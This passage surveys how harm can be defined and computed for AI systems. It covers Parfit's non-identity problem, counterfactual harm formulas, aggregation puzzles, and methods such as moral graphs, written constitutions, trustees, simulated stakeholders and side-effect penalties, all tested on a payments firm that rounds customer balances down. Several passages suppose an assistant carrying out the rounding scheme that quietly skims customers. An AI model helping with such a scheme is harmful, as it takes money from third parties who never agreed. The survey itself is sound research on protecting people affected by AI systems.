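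Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. By this principle, using up the resource is worse, since 50 is less than 80. But the principle doesn't apply when the two populations differ in size. Adding up everybody's welfare would cover those cases, but then a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

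Non-comparative and hybrid accounts base harm on the person's own condition. They can explain why a child born in constant pain suffers harm even if she could not have been born without it. They don't explain how people are harmed if their lives are good but worse than the lives other people would have had in their place. They also make it hard to say why ordinary parents don't harm their children, since every life contains some pain. Defenders of these accounts have to add that the good things in a life can justify creating it.

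Someone could also argue that the government wrongs future people without harming them, because it owes them a fair share of the resource. This argument would avoid the comparison. But the government couldn't have given these particular people their share, since they would never have lived if it had conserved the resource. Many of them might also waive their right to a share if they could, because they are glad to be alive. Scanlon's test has a similar difficulty, since a person can hardly complain about a principle without which she would not exist.

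Parfit's principle leads to the most plausible conclusion about the resource, at least when the same number of people would exist either way. Accepting it means giving up the idea that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The non-comparative account keeps that idea but applies only to people whose lives contain something seriously bad.

### Harm as a formula

Software that makes decisions needs a definition of harm that it can compute, and two teams proposed one in 2022. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, adapted the counterfactual comparative account by comparing each action with a fixed default. Let a be the action, y its outcome and U the affected person's utility. Let ā be the default action and y* the outcome it would have had. The harm is the average, over the possible values of y*, of

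max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

The zero means that a person's gains in some cases don't cancel her losses in others. For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
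| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

A system that compares only recovery rates can't choose between the two treatments, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Their method subtracts λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids causing harm. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, they found that a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while reducing the effect by only 2%.

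One of their theorems applies to reward models that score only the situation, the action and the outcome. Developers can learn such an objective from human feedback, and it may successfully penalise harmful actions where it is first used. But if the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, and there are at least two alternatives to the default, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system choose an action even though another would do the person at least as much good and less harm. Retraining it on the same objective in the new conditions doesn't help. The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely, and raters who understood the new conditions could supply a different objective.

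The measured harm depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is to leave balances alone, the payments firm harms each customer by the value of a cent. If the default is standard practice, and every firm in the industry rounds down, the harm is zero.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action itself can never count as harmful. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines has surely harmed her patient if the drug she gives him sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The paper instead measures harm against a default utility, a level of welfare that the person could expect. An action harms someone if they end up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

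Their definition of a cause solves the preemption problem by letting us hold other facts as they actually were. Jill did not shoot Jack. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the punch, Jack is unhurt, so the punch harmed him. Likewise, the firm can't excuse the rounding by pointing to a dollar fee it never charged.

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The crash injures its driver, Bob, but hitting the other car would have injured him more. On their definition the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", since the only alternative its makers had programmed was worse. If the car could have warned him, and he would then have steered clear, it strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer can use the definition to see that they disagree about which options belong in the model, though it doesn't settle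 that question.

They give no general rule for choosing the default utility, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in a country without tipping. The flexibility is a risk for the firm's customers. If banks skimmed accounts for long enough, people might come to expect it, and the definition would no longer count the skimming as harm even though they were still losing money. Richens and colleagues add that this rival definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

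Defining harm to one person does not settle how to add up harm to many. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One early death seems worse than five million headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to buy painkillers. Yet when the same risk comes from a poisonous gas, it seems worse than the one death. Beckers and colleagues attribute this circular ranking to people ignoring the small, familiar risk of driving and exaggerating the small, unfamiliar risk of gas.

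They suggest adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group, which may be a single person, to reflect the feeling that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. If a death counts as 1,000 and a headache as 0.001, five million headaches come to 5,000, which is worse than the death. A penalty of 10,000 for singling out one victim raises the death to 11,000, making it worse than the headaches. But twelve million headaches come to 12,000, so any fixed penalty only raises the number of small harms needed to outweigh a large one. People badly misjudge scattered harm, so the feeling behind the penalty may itself be mistaken.

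Later work has found other problems with counting victims. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) ranks six outcomes of tuberculosis from death (1) to complete cure (6) and compares three hypothetical options.

- No treatment leads to outcome 1 for a sixth of patients and outcome 4 for the rest.
- Strong antibiotics lead to outcome 2 for half and outcome 5 for half.
- Weak antibiotics lead to outcome 3 for five sixths and outcome 6 for the rest.

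Strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who switched each time to the option that harmed fewer people could therefore end up with one that harms most of them. The average outcome is 3.5 for all three options, and Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing averages because they can't produce a circular ranking.

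Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide the people who lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures the share of people who do worse under an action that improves the average, and separately how much they lose. If the payments firm took a cent from 999,999 customers and gave $20,000 to the last one, the average customer would gain about a cent, but the share harmed would be 99.9999%.

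*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an observer can infer from an AI system's behaviour, within limits, how much harm the system believes its decisions cause.

Philosophers still dispute the counterfactual account of harm, which underlies most of these formulas. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh that calls such accounts dominant and raises a new objection to them.

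To protect future people with any of these definitions, a programmer would first have to decide what to enter for someone who would not otherwise exist. Richens and colleagues' formula uses her utility under the default action, but if she is never born under that action, she has no utility to enter. Entering zero would make almost every policy that creates her a benefit. Using a default utility avoids this problem, since the programmer could set it at a decent standard of living for whoever is alive. But the definition that uses a default utility also requires that some alternative would have given her a better outcome, and no alternative would have done so.

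## Which methods could bring the missing people into the training?

A developer could bring the payments firm's customers into an AI system's training by asking for their views, writing a rule that protects them, appointing someone to speak for them, or penalising the system for changing their situation. Researchers have proposed all four methods, and the largest AI companies already use written rules.

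### Asking more people

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AI systems designed to follow society's combined ethical views. Baum argues that designers who favor this approach to avoid imposing their own views still impose them, because before collecting any data they have to choose whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. They can't leave these choices to the system, since somebody would first have to tell it whose opinions on the matter count, much as women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

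Baum calls the first choice standing, meaning having one's ethical views counted. That differs from having one's losses counted, since a hen can lose a great deal without holding any views on farming. He illustrates the choice with self-driving cars. One study found that a car's energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on how its makers program it. If a car learns how to drive from its passengers, it may learn to go fast, and the people who live with the pollution have no say, however many passengers are consulted.

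The method of measuring views can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses, in which discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, a future loss matters more than the same loss today, and at an infinite rate it doesn't matter at all. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in the researchers' methods. A developer who relies on living people's concern for future people could therefore get almost any answer, depending on which questionnaire they chose.

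Some projects ask the public for rules instead of ratings. In Collective Constitutional AI, people submit statements about how an AI system should behave and vote on each other's. The organisers keep the statements that win support from groups who otherwise disagree, and a language model uses them to judge outputs during training. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that the surviving statements are often vague, such as "The AI should always do the right thing". That rule doesn't help an assistant that has overlooked the customers.

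They instead propose a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than which others in a given situation. They build it in three steps.

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request and asks what she would pay attention to in answering it. It condenses her answers into a short "values card", which she can edit.
2. A language model writes stories in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether that person became wiser.
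3. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, which favours values with arrows from other high-ranking values.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old son refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The typical participant finished in 15 minutes. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest.

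Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. This could help people missing from the training, because one participant who has worked as a debt counsellor might persuade the others to care about small charges they would have ignored.

But the satisfaction figures come only from people who took part. In the homework case, the boy has the most at stake, and nobody interviewed him. In the abortion case, people disagree about whether there is an absent party, and a vote among adults can't settle that neutrally. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model's biases could affect the graph, since it wrote stories meant to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They left training a model on the result to later work.

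Wider sampling changes what developers hear. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from developers' own. Li warns, though, that such methods leave communities to work out and communicate their values, so groups without the means to organise could fall further behind. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out another risk, that people could try to bias a system that follows society's views by changing who makes up society.

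Asking about rules reaches more of the missing people than asking about outcomes. A customer can say that no firm should skim money from accounts, even if she hasn't noticed a firm taking small amounts from hers. A private interview may also reach an employee who is afraid to complain to her manager, but it can't reach animals or people who haven't been born yet.

### Writing outsiders into the rules

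A written principle can mention a hen or a person born in 2150 as easily as a customer. Anthropic uses written principles to train its Claude models and published the current version, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should consider. The first group consists of Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. The second includes third parties. For example, if Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

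Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It wants Claude to weigh harms to third parties, society and "non-human beings", and to consider the welfare of animals and all sentient beings. Several factors that it says should affect a harm's weight bear directly on the missing people. These include how many people the harm affects, which raters tend to neglect, and whether somebody consented, which is a better test than whether anyone complained. Anthropic also mentions how vulnerable the people involved are and whether the harm is reversible.

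It attaches no numbers to these factors and lists the values in no particular order, because it relies on good judgment more than strict rules. It also directs Claude to give a business the benefit of the doubt when an instruction has a plausible commercial reason and little potential for harm. A request to "standardise balance precision" might well pass that test if Claude didn't check what it meant.

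OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation, and it refers to the intent of OpenAI, developers and users. Outsiders are considered mainly under harm minimisation. None of the five values mentions animals by name. Before the revision, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) included preventing serious harm to users or others among the company's aims, but described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

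The revision also affects side effects, which often fall on outsiders. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating them is now a "user-level" principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the principle used to be at the root level, the document's most authoritative, and that users can explicitly override user-level principles. He quotes an AI model's opinion that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The arrangement is still odd for the payments firm's customers, because the firm is the user and can therefore override the principle. The customers still have whatever protection OpenAI's rules against harm provide.

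Somebody has to choose the principles. Anthropic names Amanda Askell as the main author of Claude's constitution and says a handful of colleagues and several Claude models contributed. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy also helped. In Baum's terms, a small group has standing, however generously it provides for everybody else. The group can protect people who will never be able to answer a survey, but those people depend on its goodwill.

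Models also have to apply the principles, and both companies acknowledge that theirs don't always do so. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI built to check this. How a developer teaches the principles also matters. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found in *Constitutional Adapters* that small models trained on stories and advice based on Claude's constitution resisted misuse in long conversations better than models that only had a summary in their prompt.

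Neither result shows how models treat outsiders in ordinary work. The travel-booking test described earlier is more relevant. Even Claude Opus 4.8 did no better on it than random choice. The test was hard, but it suggests that a model can have animal welfare on its list of values and still overlook it when nobody brings it up.

### Speaking for those who cannot be asked

Baum suggests measurement by proxy when someone can't be surveyed or observed. An available person describes the views that the unavailable one would have. He compares this to giving a trusted associate your vote when you can't attend a meeting, and notes that other writers have proposed representatives for future generations in today's democracies. A developer could appoint trustees for hens, future people or a firm's customers, and let them provide a share of the ratings.

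The result could depend entirely on the size of that share. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so if their trustees' votes were weighted by population, nobody else's would matter. Giving bacteria standing would cause the same problem, because they far outnumber people. If future people instead had one seat on a panel of 500, their trustee would hardly ever change the result.

Trustees for animals must also work out what the animals want. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but Baum thinks they would have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret the results. He leaves it to designers to decide whether animals should have a say, and sees risks either way. Robots already manage livestock on some farms, and if they learn only from people, they could adopt a manager's callousness while replacing farmhands who may have had some sympathy for the animals.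 Robots that learned from the animals too might find ways to treat them better without producing less, but they might also cut production, or even conclude that the animals should go free.

A trustee has a clear advantage over an ordinary rater, even if the same person does both jobs, because someone asked to speak for anyone an answer might hurt will look for those people. A rater asked which answer is more helpful thinks about the user. The trustee may still not represent the people she finds accurately. A developer could test a trustee for the firm's customers by having her predict their answers and then surveying them, but nobody can run that test for people who will live in 2150.

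Language models can also stand in for the missing people, at far less cost. In the best-known test of their accuracy, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each in 2024. They gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

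That is impressive, but the model had two hours of material on each person. For a customer whom nobody has interviewed, it has to rely on what it has learned about people like her, and it may produce a stereotype. Running the simulation a million times wouldn't provide a million independent opinions, because every simulated customer would share the model's blind spots. Animals and future people can't give real answers to compare with the simulated ones, so testing the simulation on living Americans wouldn't show that it is accurate for them.

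Simulation is most useful for unaware parties. A developer can tell a simulated customer exactly what the firm did and ask what she thinks, which the firm will never do with the real customer. In Pang and colleagues' simulated scenes, characters heard only about actions they could perceive or needed to know about, but a developer could drop that restriction. A simulated employee can also say what she thinks of working late every Friday without risking her job. But an accurate simulation of Jayamma, the brick carrier who had come to accept lower pay than the men, would accept it too.

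### Penalties that need nobody's opinion

Other researchers try to make an AI agent do its task while changing little else in the world. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's suggestion of holding every unmentioned attribute at its present level. With this approach, nobody has to list what matters to outsiders or guess what they would say.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could get the world from state x to state y, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent can't get there at all, R is 0. Suppose an action leaves the world in state s when it would otherwise have been in state b, the baseline. The penalty is the average, over all possible states y, of

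max{0, R(b; y) − R(s; y)}

For example, suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms and a vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. Changing rooms takes one step, and so does breaking the vase. If γ is 0.9, moving to the other room brings a penalty of 0.0475. Moving there and breaking the vase brings a penalty of 0.475, ten times as much, because the robot can never again reach a state with the vase whole. The developer subtracts some multiple of the penalty from the robot's reward, and the robot learns to go around the vase.

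The result depends on the baseline, and each obvious choice can go wrong. The examples in the table are based on simulated worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that other people want, such as a diner eating a dish from a sushi conveyor |
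| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It undoes its own good work, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would have broken it |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent did nothing from now on | It doesn't repair damage it has set in motion, such as closing a door it opened before the wind knocks over a vase |

The last problem could easily arise with the rounding scheme. Once the firm's code runs every night, doing nothing means letting it run, so under the stepwise baseline each further cent adds nothing to the agent's penalty. When the agent installs the code, the penalty has to account for all those future nights.

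Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve goals rather than its ability to reach states. The developer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and compares how well it could achieve each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, whether the agent's ability rises or falls. In small simulated worlds, agents with random auxiliary goals avoided side effects that nobody had told them about. Turner and colleagues later got good results in a larger simulation with a single random auxiliary goal.

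Both penalties measure what the agent can do, so they protect other people only to the extent that those people need the same things. In 2022, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed a more direct method, in which the agent's reward includes the rewards that others could earn after it acts. To calculate this, the developer needs at least a rough idea of what those others might be trying to do. The bystander empowerment that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't require this, but it barely changes when someone loses a cent.

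Penalties for side effects can protect people who are absent or unaware, because those people don't have to speak or even know about the act. They may also help future people, because using up a resource or wiping out a species puts many states of the world permanently out of reach. But relative reachability, one such penalty, doesn't depend on who owns whatever is damaged, and it barely counts losses that the agent could reverse, whether or not it ever does. Researchers have tested these methods mostly in simple simulated worlds, and nobody could list the possible states of the world for an assistant that writes business plans.

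### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers have chosen the wrong target. In their view, an AI system with a particular job should follow the standards appropriate to that job, and people's ratings are useful only as evidence of those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, and it leaves hard choices to the user. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, or refuse to help.

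If ratings are only evidence, developers don't have to give every rater an equal vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that on questions of harm, developers could choose raters from the people most directly affected, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In their example, a language model generates copyrighted stories that most users would enjoy, but the copyright holders could have a veto.

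Giving each affected person a veto is a simple answer to diffuse harm. Even if a million people are affected, one objection is enough to block the action, so nobody has to add up small losses. For the same reason, vetoes can't cover everything. A new bus route might help a whole city and slightly annoy one resident, and few people think he should be able to stop it. Somebody has to decide which matters each person may veto, which amounts to deciding what rights people have.

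Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards. They call this approach contractualist, using the term broadly to cover both Scanlon's theory and theories based on bargaining. Its advantages are largely practical. AI companies need to be willing to accept limits that also bind their rivals, but they don't have to be unusually benevolent. People who disagree about what is valuable may still agree on what nobody should do. A system can also follow a limited set of rules more easily than it can infer everyone's preferences.

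Real negotiations are slow, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes use the agreement people would have reached. One way to predict it is virtual bargaining, in which a person or machine works out what deal the parties would strike if they could talk. The researchers say much of the technical work remains to be done.

Bargaining works poorly for missing people because the outcome reflects what each side can offer or threaten. A hen can do neither, nor can anyone born next century. If an agreement counts as fair whenever everyone who takes part gains, those left out can lose everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding version, in which developers must be able to justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. That would do more for people with no bargaining power, though a hen would still need a trustee to reject standards on her behalf.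 It also brings back Scanlon's difficulty with losses that are small for each person but large in total.

### How the methods compare

Developers can combine these methods with the floors on individual welfare and the hindsight ratings described earlier, but those also protect only the people someone has included in the calculation.

| Method | Absent | Diffuse | Unaware | Non-objecting | Remaining gap |
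|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider sampling and moral graphs | Strangers only | If people judge rules instead of their own losses | If people judge rules in advance | If they can answer safely | Nobody can invite animals or future people |
| Written principles | Yes, if the authors think of them | If the principles mention numbers | If the model notices the harm | If the principles require consent | A few people write them, and models apply them unevenly |
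| Human trustees | Yes | If the trustee counts people | Yes | Yes, though she may overrule their real views | Nobody can check a trustee for future people |
| Simulated stakeholders | Strangers best | If the developer adds up the replies | Yes, because the developer can tell them | Partly, since a good imitation copies adaptation | Shared blind spots, and no accuracy test for animals or future people |
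| Reachability and attainable utility penalties | Indirectly | Poorly | Yes | Yes | Choice of baseline, and reversible losses |
| Rewarding other people's success | If the agent models them | If it adds up their losses | Yes | Partly, since their goals may be adapted | Somebody must estimate what they want |
| Norms and simulated agreement | Strangers, and others through a trustee | When the loss violates a right | Yes | When the norm requires consent | Somebody must decide who bargains and what they start with |

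### The cent under four methods

Suppose the developer uses relative reachability. The firm has a ledger and holds the $10,000, so it could return every cent the next day. If γ is 0.99 and a refund takes one step, the penalty can't exceed 0.01, because any state the firm could reach before is now at most one step further away. The scheme is worth +1 to the firm, so the assistant goes ahead unless the developer multiplies the penalty by at least 100. The penalty would still be at most 0.01 if the firm took a hundred dollars from each account, as long as it still had the money to refund.

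Attainable utility preservation might discourage the scheme, but for the wrong reason. An extra $10,000 in the firm's account lets an assistant that controls the account do more, and the method penalizes that change. An honest sale for $10,000 would incur the same penalty.

An agent that values other people's success can do better. If it adds each customer's loss of 0.001 to the firm's gain, the total is −999 and it refuses. But if the developer has it average the customers' losses instead of adding them, the result is 0.999 and it takes the money.

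The assistant could work out what the firm and its customers would agree to. The firm gains only what its customers lose, so no way of dividing the proceeds would leave both sides better off, and they would have no deal to make. This is true however many customers there are, so the assistant doesn't have to multiply each customer's loss by the number of customers.

The answer would change if rounding also saved the firm $30,000 in processing costs. It could then pay every customer two cents, leaving each a cent better off, and still make $20,000. Most customers would probably agree to that, so the firm has a good reason to ask them.

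Bargaining also needs a baseline. If the firm has been rounding balances down for years, stopping would cost it $10,000 each time and the customers would gain the same amount, so again no deal benefits both sides. A simulated negotiation that started from current practice would let the firm keep rounding down. To protect the customers, the negotiation has to start from what belongs to each side, and someone must settle that first.
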